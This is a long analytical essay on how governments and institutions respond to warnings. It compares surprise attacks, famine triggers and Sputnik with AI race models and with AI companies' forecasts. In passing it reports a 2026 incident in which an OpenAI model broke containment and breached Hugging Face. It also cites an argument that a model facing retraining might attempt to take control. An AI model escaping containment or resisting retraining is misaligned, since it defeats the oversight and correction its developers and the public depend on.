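Another remedy is to decide on the response before the warning comes. An if-then commitment does this by tying a stated action to a stated indicator, and some AI companies have made such commitments. In principle, this prevents leaders from raising the standard of evidence when acting becomes inconvenient. But the military examples are discouraging. Henderson relied on the Anglo-German naval agreement as an indicator, and Israeli officers relied on Hamas fighters' phones. In both cases the indicator showed nothing alarming while the danger grew, and people took this as reassurance.

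Famine warnings have a similar problem when the trigger for aid measures the harm itself. Under the international standard, an area is in famine when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, more than 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day. Forecasters began to warn of a crisis in Somalia in the second half of 2010, but large-scale aid came only after the United Nations declared a famine on 20 July 2011. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson later estimated that the crisis had killed about 258,000 people, roughly half of them before the declaration. The threshold was objective and prompted donors to act, but it was set so high that the response was bound to be late.

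Triggers based on forecasts can work much better. In 2020 the United Nations agreed to pay for help in Bangladesh as soon as forecasts of flooding on the Jamuna river crossed a set level. The forecasts crossed that level in July, and more than 23,000 households received about $53 each, many before the flood peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues compared recipients with similar households that had received nothing, and found recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. The money and delivery were already arranged, so nobody had to argue for a response after the forecast came in.

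Floods are an easier case than attacks because they happen often enough for forecasters to fill in all four cells of the table and choose a sensible threshold. An enemy that discovers an indicator can also avoid it or set it off on purpose, which a river can't do. The Bangladesh scheme also shows how much depends on the cost of a false alarm. If the flood had not come, poor families would have received $53 they didn't strictly need.

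Some military precautions take so little effort that an army can adopt them without a trigger, or even without believing that an attack is coming. In the days before the October 1973 war, Israeli Military Intelligence still thought that Syria did not intend to fight, but the army sent an armoured brigade to the Golan Heights anyway because of the forces across the border, raising the number of Israeli tanks there from 77 to 177. The army had also moved a reserve brigade to a camp closer to the front during the false alarm earlier that year. Gat thinks these two moves saved the Golan.

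## What these findings predict for AI, and where the comparison fails

AI companies announce what they intend to build, and both they and outside researchers warn about the consequences. If institutions treat these statements as they treated earlier announcements and warnings, seven things should follow.

1. Spending and released products will move governments more than statements do. During the Berlin crisis, a hostile action alarmed the White House much more than a public threat. Something similar happened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and shocked American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that it did not shock most AI researchers, because papers, patents and commercial activity had already shown China's progress. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance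 of AI* (2025) reports that support for regulating AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But prominent researchers and executives also issued warnings in 2023, so the product may not deserve all the credit. A government that imposed binding rules because of a company's stated goal, before any product or large investment, would count against the prediction.

2. People will react to the same announcement according to what they already think of the speaker. Carter's advisers drew different conclusions from the same Soviet actions, and Iran's nuclear concessions persuaded mainly those who distrusted Iran least. The evidence on AI is mixed. In a seven-country survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulation, but trust in technology firms and political ideology made no significant difference.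 However, the survey measured support for regulation in general, not reactions to a particular company. A better test is to ask people beforehand what would change their minds. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI spent eight weeks looking for indicators, mostly due by 2030, that would do so. If the sceptics change their estimates as they said they would, the prediction is wrong about them.

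3. Officials will accept that AI is dangerous in general but wait for a specific, dated warning before taking burdensome precautions. Shin Bet's managers held back an accurate report because they expected better intelligence if an attack came close. Expert warnings about AI are mostly general. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts assessed 24 areas of risk and judged 18 of them at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. Officials also have a selfish reason to ask for more detail. Langan Riekhof and Lin observe that policymakers can deflect blame for their own inaction by pointing to a failure of warning. The prediction fails if governments adopt burdensome restrictions on the strength of general estimates like these.

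4. Vivid incidents and personal contact will outweigh series of measurements. Chamberlain and Reagan relied on their impressions of leaders they had met, and a single invasion changed Carter's view of Soviet aims. A president may likewise learn more from a meeting with a chief executive than from a chart of test scores. Specialist agencies may do the opposite, as intelligence services did when they counted missiles. A leader who changed policy because of a steady rise in test scores, with no incident to point to, would be good evidence against the prediction.

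5. Missed forecasts and suspect motives will lower belief in later warnings. Israel's chief of staff lost credibility after the false alarm of May 1973, and the memory of Iraq hurt American warnings about Ukraine. Near misses can have a similar effect. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes people who hear how often the Cold War nearly turned nuclear and conclude that it was never going to. Some loss of belief is reasonable, so the most telling cases are those in which people dismiss a warning they could have checked for themselves. If they believe speakers with failed forecasts or obvious interests as readily as anyone else, the prediction is wrong.

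6. Governments will adopt cheap measures first, and measures that reverse existing policy last. Clinton chose covert action against al-Qaeda, and Israel was slow to accept that its policy of buying calm in Gaza was failing. For AI, the cheap measures include research institutes, reporting rules and voluntary commitments. Limits on development should come last, especially in countries that are counting on AI for growth or military advantage. The prediction fails if such a country limits development before it has tried the lighter measures.

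7. Inside organisations, warnings will stall below the top, or managers will reinterpret a threshold once they reach it. Siman-Tov's superior kept his reports from headquarters in 1973, and in 2023 Israeli officers explained the activated SIM cards as another drill. A company that stopped at a threshold it had published, at real cost to itself, would count against the prediction. So would a company that delayed a release because of a junior employee's warning. Revising a threshold isn't always a failure, since the old one may have been a bad choice. It looks worse if most revisions loosen the rule and come shortly before it would have applied.

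Anyone deriving predictions in December 2026 already knows much of what companies and governments have done, and will tend to choose predictions that fit it. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the history of surprise attacks explains anything about AI. Some predictions would probably come true even if that history were irrelevant, since governments start with measures that take little money or effort in most areas of policy. Failed predictions are more informative, and events after December 2026 will be a fairer test.

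### How an AI company differs from an attacker

An attacker usually gains from secrecy, while an AI company gains customers, staff and investors from publicity. Many companies say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. A company that will never build AGI has almost as much reason to say this as one that will, so the announcement alone should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether it will succeed. This strengthens the prediction that governments respond more to products than to statements. The benefits of publicity also strengthen the prediction about suspect motives. But companies that want attention show off their products, so governments can learn details about AI that they could rarely learn about an enemy's plans, and they have less excuse to wait for a more specific warning.

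In 1973 Sadat made the threats and an Israeli lieutenant raised the alarm, but the heads of AI companies often both announce the plans and warn about them. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more. Listeners can treat such a warning as honest, because it invites regulation, or as advertising, because it makes the product sound powerful. Their choice will probably depend on their existing opinion of the company, so this difference from 1973 strengthens the prediction that reactions follow prior views. A company that believes its own warnings still has a reason to keep building AI if it expects a less careful rival to go ahead anyway. This is why it is weak to argue, as some listeners do, that people who believed the warnings would stop.

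People who doubt that AI companies will build AGI mostly question their ability, not their sincerity. Costly signals are evidence of sincerity, but a sincere company can still spend billions on something that doesn't work. This weakens the prediction for spending and strengthens it for released products, which people can try for themselves. It may also weaken the prediction that measurements count for little, because a government can test a model's hacking ability but could not test Sadat's resolve. Doubts about feasibility can also be badly wrong. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years earlier than American intelligence had estimated.

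An AI company is also subject to its government's laws, so the government can demand its documents, test its models and restrict their use. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports, for example, that the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. Israel could not inspect Hamas's headquarters or order the group to delay. Firm measures taken under these legal powers are also cheaper than a mobilisation and do not risk starting a war. This weakens the predictions that officials will wait for a dated warning and leave strong measures until last. Legal powers help much less with foreign companies, which for American officials are mainly Chinese.

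Finally, AI projects promise benefits. Nobody in Israel hoped to gain from an Egyptian attack, so the main cost of a precaution was calling up soldiers. A government that restricts AI may also give up economic growth, medical advances and military power. If these lost benefits triple what the government gives up by taking a precaution, the probability of harm that justifies it triples too, for example from 8.3% to 25%. This strengthens the prediction that measures requiring little sacrifice will come first, and it gives officials a better reason to wait. But they should be wary of using the promised benefits as an excuse, because the estimates often come from the AI companies.

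### The argument that a disaster would leave the race unchanged

A warning shot is a limited AI accident or misuse that could alert people to a larger danger. If vivid incidents matter as much as the historical record suggests, a warning shot might prompt governments to act even if they have ignored years of statements. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes this with a game-theoretic model.

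Two countries are racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays for deployment and wins the prize if the system works safely. If the system goes wrong, both countries suffer equally. Suppose the prize is worth 20, deployment costs 10, and there is an 80% chance that the system works safely. If a failure would cost each country 100, the expected results are:

Deploying first: 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −14

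Letting the rival deploy first: −0.2 × 100 = −20

Both results are bad, but going first is better by 6. The expected damage, 0.2 × 100, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. The remaining difference, 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6, doesn't depend on the size of the disaster. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger disaster, and adds the result if neither country deploys.

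| Loss to each country if AGI fails | Deploy first | Rival deploys first | Advantage of going first | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +2 | −4 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | −14 | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −194 | −200 | 6 | 0 |

A country may therefore rush to deploy a system even though it expects the system to do it more harm than good. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With a loss of 100, the region runs from 12.5, above which going first is better than going second, to 37.5, above which deployment is worthwhile in its own right. With a loss of 1,000, the upper end rises to 262.5.

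In a nuclear standoff, the risk of disaster gives a country a reason to wait, because by not striking it can hope to avoid the war altogether. In Tan's AI race, waiting offers no protection from the disaster. Even if both countries learn from a warning shot that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, the advantage of going first stays the same.

It may even speed up the race. Suppose each country thinks its own system has an 80% chance of working safely and its rival's only 70%. With a loss of 100, the advantage of going first rises from 6 to 16, and with a loss of 1,000 it rises to 106. Tan calls the extra amount the "saviour premium" and thinks the heads of several AI companies already reason this way.

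Tan proposes changing the payoffs. If only the country that deployed an unsafe system had to pay a penalty, the penalty would not cancel out. In the example, a penalty of 30 if the system failed would remove the advantage of going first. Tan recommends a stricter standard, under which a country deploys only if the two countries together expect to gain. This requires a penalty of 200, twice the loss to each country. Tan acknowledges that no one could post enough collateral to cover a global catastrophe, so the scheme is better suited to survivable accidents. Sharing the prize would also help, and in the example, guaranteeing the loser 40% of it would meet the same standard. Tan accepts that a warning shot could work if it led governments to introduce measures like these.

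*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the emphasis on private costs. Falling behind drove players towards unsafe choices, but their behaviour also depended on how much private risk they faced.

The conclusion about warning shots is less secure than the algebra, because Tan assumes that a warning shot changes only beliefs about how bad a disaster would be. An accident would also be evidence about how likely these systems are to fail, and that probability does not cancel completely out of the comparison. If the chance of success in the example fell from 80% to 40%, deploying first would give −62 and letting the rival go first −60, so each country would prefer to wait. With a prize of 200, however, going first would still be better by 70. The argument that a disaster would change nothing therefore holds only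 if the prize is very large compared with the cost of deployment and goes almost entirely to the winner.

### Models in which greater danger favours restraint

Tan also assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy. If the rival would hold back instead, a country would get zero by also holding back. The last column of the table shows that it would gain by deploying when the loss is 20, but not when it is 100 or 1,000. A warning shot could then remove the reason to deploy, provided that each side trusted the other to wait.

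*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries choosing between normal and accelerated development. If either accelerates, both bear the extra risk. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and accelerating against a slower rival raises the chance of winning from 50% to 75%. Accelerating is then worth an extra 20, before counting the extra risk. If both countries put the expected damage from that risk at 10, each should accelerate whatever the other does. If they put it at 30, each should keep to the normal pace as long as the other does.

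Mutual acceleration remains stable even then, because a country whose rival is accelerating will bear the extra risk anyway. The cancellation effect therefore appears in this model too, but only once the rival has accelerated. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires a shared assessment of the danger and ways to verify what the other side is doing.

The LessWrong essay makes a similar argument about the probability of disaster. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a mutual pause becomes stable once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. A commenter objects that a leader may value victory much more highly than these ratios assume, because it could mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age. If winning were as good as catastrophe would be bad, the threshold would be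 50%.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) likewise describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which both sides benefit from cooperating if each can rely on the other. Using a later RAND model, Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

In these models, a warning shot has to change what each government expects the other to do, as well as how dangerous each thinks AI is. A public accident would do this better than a secret report, because each government would know that the other had seen it. But the two governments might still interpret it differently. Washington could treat an accident in a Chinese laboratory as proof of Chinese carelessness, which would increase the saviour premium instead of encouraging a pause.

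### The Sputnik comparison

Sputnik is a closer precedent for AI announcements than any surprise attack, because it was a technology its builders had announced in advance. Popular Science's *How the Stage was Set for the Satellite Race* recounts that both the United States and the Soviet Union had said years earlier that they would launch satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that began in July 1957. TASS's *Sputnik Launch* (1957), the official Soviet statement on the satellite, reminded readers that the press had already reported these plans.

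According to an Associated Press article in the South China Morning Post, declassified documents show that the CIA and members of the Eisenhower administration knew about the Sputnik plan and that the satellite could be in orbit by the end of 1957. The launch mostly surprised the public. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* describes how an outcry in the American press forced Eisenhower to strengthen the American satellite programme and persuaded the Soviet leaders to press ahead with a second Sputnik. In 1958 the government created the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, which still funds military technology.

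The reaction to Sputnik supports the predictions that products count for more than statements and that vivid events count for more than a series of reports. Eisenhower already had the information, but the launch changed what the public demanded of him. It gives less reason to hope that an AI shock will lead to caution. Sputnik harmed nobody and showed that a rival was ahead, so the obvious response was to go faster. DeepSeek's R1 resembles it in this respect. An accident that revealed a danger in a country's own systems would be a clearer reason for restraint, though a government might still respond to an AI-assisted cyberattack by buying more AI for defence.

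### Whether a warning shot will come, and whether governments need one

Some people think governments can act before a disaster happens. The blog essay *Warning shots* argues that politicians could wait for disasters in other fields because their own lives weren't clearly at stake, whereas advanced AI could kill them too. The essay compares AI with nuclear weapons, which governments recognised as destructive before anyone had detonated one. A commenter replies that most people's beliefs about such dangers are emotional and change only after a visceral experience, although a realistic fictional scenario might be enough.

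The nuclear record offers some support to both. Governments understood the danger early, but according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi*, effective treaties came only after two decades of escalation and a near miss over Cuba. If AI follows the same course, politicians may come to believe in the danger without a disaster and still not agree on what to do about it.

A clear warning shot may never come. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) suggests that people would probably lose control of AI gradually at first, without an obvious alarm. An older view, associated with the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, was that clear evidence would arrive only when it was too late to act. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the case for this view is weaker now because companies often retrain and replace models, so a model that expected to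 lose its goals might make a clumsy attempt to take control before it could succeed. Such an attempt might be ambiguous, and the essay recommends preparing for ambiguous cases in particular. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes no firm view on whether major warning events will happen, but says society is not prepared to make full use of them.

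Writers also disagree about how much a warning shot has to achieve. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* counts one as convincing only if more than half of policymakers then want to stop AI development. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that a July 2026 incident, in which an OpenAI model broke containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, added to the debate about safety. Adding to the debate is a much lower standard than persuading most policymakers. *Warning shots* counts the incident as a less harmful warning shot and argues that events like it, together with public statements by experts, could eventually be enough.

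In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, while members of the public put it at 35%. The experts thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. People could easily blame such events on a hacker or an operator, so even a deadly one might not persuade them that AI itself was the danger.

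If such an event happens, the median expert thought it equally likely to come before or after 2035, which implies a chance of about 31% by then. The median expert also saw a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034. Combining medians gives only a rough estimate, but the experts seem to expect governments to restrict a release before any disaster on this scale. Those who expected early restrictions cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected later ones argued that companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action.

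## What AI companies have announced and how well it has held up

AI companies were announcing their aims well before they had anything to sell. OpenAI (2015) wrote in its founding statement that AI might one day match people at virtually every intellectual task, but that it was hard to predict when. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, recalled in a January 2025 blog post, *Reflections*, that very few people cared at the time, and that those who did mostly thought OpenAI had no chance. They doubted the company's ability, much as Israeli officers later doubted that Hamas could carry out its plan.

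The announcements have since become bolder. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) said that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive this decade. In September 2024 Altman said it could be just "a few thousand days" away (Morris, 2024). A month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what he calls "powerful AI".

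In 2025 Google DeepMind included a forecast in a safety paper, according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*. Altman made further predictions in *The Gentle Singularity*, as did Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence* (2025). That October Altman set two targets for automating OpenAI's research, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In January 2026 Amodei predicted in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might soon build its own successors. By July 2026 Altman had told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses people, Fortune (2026) reported.

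The table also includes a forecast that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, made in an interview on his social network X.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2015 | OpenAI | AI may reach "human performance on virtually every intellectual task" | No date | Too vague to judge |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | "Solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years" | July 2027 | Not yet due, but OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 |
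| July 2023 | OpenAI | Give that problem 20% of the computing power secured so far | Over four years, to July 2027 | Missed, according to people familiar with the team |
| Apr 2024 | Musk, xAI | AI will probably be smarter than the smartest human in 2025, or within two years | End of 2025 to April 2026 | Missed |
| Sept 2024 | Altman, in Morris | "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days" | No clear date | Too vague to judge |
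| Oct 2024 | Amodei | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | 2026 at the earliest | Too vague to judge, though models now meet part of his definition |
| Jan 2025 | Altman | AI agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Missed, except in programming |
| Apr 2025 | Google DeepMind, in Axios | AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 | 2030 | Not yet due |
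| June 2025 | Altman | "Systems that can figure out novel insights" will likely arrive | End of 2026 | Met |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg | "Developing superintelligence is now in sight" | No date | Too vague to judge |
| Oct 2025 | Altman, in Engadget | An "intern-level AI research assistant" is plausible | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Oct 2025 | Altman, in Engadget | So is "a legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | Not yet due |
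| Jan 2026 | Amodei | AI that "autonomously builds the next" generation may be only 1–2 years away | January 2027 to January 2028 | Not yet due |

### The hits

Altman's forecast of novel insights came true on any reading. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. In July the mathematician Terence Tao discussed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, that people had found with Anthropic's model Fable. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis on LessWrong in December, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. But the forecast was safer than these results suggest, because Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system had found a new way to multiply small matrices in May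 2025, a month before Altman's post, and some people would already have called that a novel insight.

The research intern is a less clear success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines it as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent effort for each human working day, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The success rates, which are more relevant, generally rose between January and July, but people still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

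Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. That's a good reason to discount the announcement, but it has independent support. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that public models succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. OpenAI probably met its target, on a fairly modest definition of an intern.

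### The misses and the claims nobody can check

Altman's forecast about agents in 2025 mostly failed. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes how OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes trying to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Programming was the exception. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products by January 2026.

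Newport concluded that people should stop caring about what AI might do and react to what it can do now. This would have been poor advice for 2026. OpenAI's chief product officer had said that agents would fill out paperwork and book hotel rooms in 2025. Fortune reported that in December 2026 OpenAI gave anyone paying $20 a month access to agents that browse the web, send email and make purchases. The forecast missed by about a year, but it would still have helped a company decide how to prepare for agents.

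Musk's forecast failed more clearly. In September 2026, months after his later deadline, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. People would have little reason to do this work if AI were smarter than the smartest human.

Amodei's forecast is harder to assess, even though he defined his terms more carefully than anyone else in the table. He defines powerful AI as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and is more skilled than the best people at anything done through a computer. Its makers must also be able to run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Models can now prove unsolved theorems, one of his examples, but the amount of steering they need at OpenAI suggests they fall short of the full definition.

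That doesn't make him wrong, because he wrote only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. In January 2026 he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, which moved the earliest date to 2027. One change doesn't count much against a forecaster, but if the date keeps moving at this rate, nobody will ever be able to show that he was mistaken.

Altman's "few thousand days" is even vaguer. It could mean March 2030, if he meant 2,000 days, or June 2038, if he meant 5,000. He also predicted that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world, but factory robots have done that for decades, so it's unclear what would count as new. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi called such predictions bold, except for the "may" and the uncertainty about what the words mean. Fortune (2025) noted that "superintelligence" is also a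 vague term, so it's unclear what Zuckerberg was claiming was in sight.

Of the thirteen claims, two have come true, three have failed, and eight are not yet due or too vague to judge. The 40% success rate among the five settled claims is unreliable, partly because five cases are very few and partly because the choice of claims affects the result. People tend to quote forecasts that were strikingly right or embarrassingly wrong. Eight of the thirteen claims come from OpenAI or its chief executive. Executives are also more cautious in writing than in conversation, so a table made mostly of written statements leaves out many of their bolder claims. Hardly anyone remembers what AI companies that have since closed promised. A fairer test would collect every dated claim each company made in a given year, before the outcomes were known.

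### Why companies announce their goals

The most obvious reason is money. In 2019 Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* that OpenAI had adopted a new legal structure largely to raise more capital for building AGI. TechSpot pointed out that when Altman posted that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away, OpenAI was trying to raise $6–6.5 billion.

Companies can make even bolder claims in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a 2023 pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". So far this looks wrong. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, a Chinese one, was about three months behind the best public models from any company.

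Announcements also attract staff. OpenAI's post about controlling superintelligence ended by inviting researchers and engineers to apply for jobs. An ambitious goal helps a company recruit even if the company never reaches it, because many good researchers would rather work on the hardest problem available.

Some executives say they are trying to warn people. Amodei wrote in 2024 that he and Anthropic talked mostly about risks because market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, and because companies that praise their own technology can sound like propagandists. He described his 2026 essay as an attempt to "jolt people awake". OpenAI says it publishes details of its research progress so that the public can have a say in how AI develops. These may well be their real reasons, but an executive who cared only about sales would also have had an incentive to give them, so they are weak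 evidence of motive.

### Which announcements are costly

Most of the claims in the table are cheap talk. Zuckerberg, for example, gave up nothing by writing that superintelligence was in sight. A dated target is slightly riskier, because missing it is embarrassing, and journalists did go back to the research intern target when it fell due. Altman had reduced that risk in advance by calling the target only "plausible", and OpenAI reduced it further by judging for itself whether it had met the target.

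OpenAI reportedly did not keep its promise to give its safety team 20% of its computing power, which had looked like a costly signal because a company that didn't care about safety would hardly give away a fifth of its scarcest resource. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One of them said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

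Because the promise was ambiguous, it did little to bind OpenAI. A promise binds a company only if outsiders can see when it is broken, and outsiders could not see how OpenAI divided up its chips. The shortfall came to light only through resignations and anonymous sources, ten months later. A promise with a published formula and an outside auditor would have been much more informative.

Spending is harder to fake than stated intentions. In a securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, so at that rate the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue. OpenAI's first backers committed $1 billion in 2015, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Meta announced a $14.8 billion investment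 in the data company Scale AI a few weeks before Zuckerberg's letter, according to PPC Land.

Anthropic's commitments resemble what Quek calls installment costs because, to the extent that the contracts are binding, Anthropic will have to pay whether or not powerful AI arrives. A company that only pretended to believe in its technology would be foolish to sign such contracts.

Spending can be evidence that a company believes its own announcement, but it can't show that the technology will work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the companies announcing superintelligence sincerely expect to build it and half don't. Of the sincere companies, 30% will succeed, and none of the insincere ones will. Before seeing any contracts, an observer should give a company a 15% chance of success. If 80% of the sincere companies and 10% of the insincere ones sign enormous contracts, then a company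 that signs has an 89% chance of being sincere and a 27% chance of success. Larger contracts could never raise the chance of success above 30% on this evidence, because sincere companies don't yet know whether they will succeed, and those that will fail are as likely to sign as those that won't.

Money can also help bring about success. Amodei points to a decade in which AI systems improved predictably as companies added computing power and training. If this trend continues, spending $895 billion makes powerful AI more likely, and the 30% in the example should be higher. But the size of Anthropic's bills is not evidence that the trend will continue.

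Anthropic's spending commitments may not show that it believes in superintelligence. It can use the same data centres to sell coding assistants, so a company that expected only a growing market for ordinary AI products might sign similar contracts. The commitments would be better evidence of that belief if the computing power were useless without superintelligence. In Quek's experiments, the most persuasive costs were those that the side making the threat would recover only by carrying it out. Data centres mostly don't meet that condition, because Anthropic could also recover their cost by selling ordinary AI products.

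Some statements are informative because they are awkward for the speaker, as Trager argued about diplomacy. In the post announcing its research intern, OpenAI wrote that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds the next. This admission is much less flattering than a general warning that AI is dangerous, and it counts against the promise to solve the problem by July 2027.

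### The argument that it is hype

Many sceptics think that talk of superintelligence is mainly a way of selling things. Lindsay (2025), a scholar of technology and war at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes this case at length in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. He argues that hopes of an AI paradise and fears of an AI apocalypse both help to sell AI products and policies, at a time when Morgan Stanley expects total investment in American data centres to reach $3 trillion by 2029. Defence contractors benefit from the prospect of China or Russia winning the race. Even calls for safety rules can be self-serving, because the rules would make it harder for new companies to compete.

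Lindsay accuses executives of bullshit as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defines it, which is speech meant to persuade without any interest in whether it is true. This is not quite the same as accusing them of lying. If he is right, asking whether an announcement is sincere misses the point, because the speaker has no settled belief behind it. Definitions of AGI also vary so much that a company can present almost any result as a step towards it. The table partly supports him, since nobody can judge four of the thirteen claims. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) similarly complains that many of Altman's statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts to think about the future.

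Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. He argues that computers don't care about anything and so cannot make the commitments on which human judgement depends. He thinks excitement about AGI distracts people from more ordinary dangers, such as officers trusting automated systems too much, governments stumbling into long wars they expected AI to win, and the investment boom ending in a financial crisis. O'Sullivan in Noema (December 2025) and Lennard in The Intercept (September 2026) also argue that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now.

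Much of this is true of the announcements. A company with a strong motive to exaggerate deserves little belief when it offers no evidence. But the motive is not evidence that the company will fail, and some of the evidence that it may succeed comes from people with no product to sell, such as the nine outside mathematicians who checked OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture. Lindsay could reply that he always expected machines to beat people at many specific tasks, as they did at chess, but that reply becomes less convincing as the tasks come to include original research.

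The commercial motive also explains less than it seems to. Executives who sell AI don't all say that AGI is close, as they should if they simply said whatever sold best. Lockwood, who collects such predictions, records that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI to start emerging between 2030 and 2035, and that the head of the Chinese company Baidu thought it was more than ten years away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doesn't sell AI and campaigns against building superintelligence. Its paper *The Problem* (2024) still takes the companies' stated goal seriously, and MIRI's researchers wrote that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. MIRI has an interest too, since it asks the public for donations, but its interest is hardly the same as Altman's.

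Whether attention to future dangers crowds out attention to present ones depends on the case. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, it did immediate harm and gave a hint of worse to come. Better containment would have helped with both. Other present harms, such as officers' excessive trust in automated systems, have little to do with superintelligence and could easily be neglected.

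Governments can act before deciding who is right. Suppose officials think there is a 75% chance that Lindsay is right that AGI is practically impossible, and a 40% chance of AGI within ten years if he is wrong. They should then put the overall chance of AGI within ten years at 10%, which is enough to justify at least some cheap preparation for a development this disruptive.

Lindsay's warning about a financial crisis holds up best, because it doesn't depend on whether AGI is possible. Anthropic's revenue grew about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after growing about 144% in the second. If growth slows much further, the company could struggle to pay for its $895 billion of commitments, and its suppliers and lenders could suffer heavy losses even if powerful AI arrives a few years later.

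## How governments have responded to AI announcements and warnings

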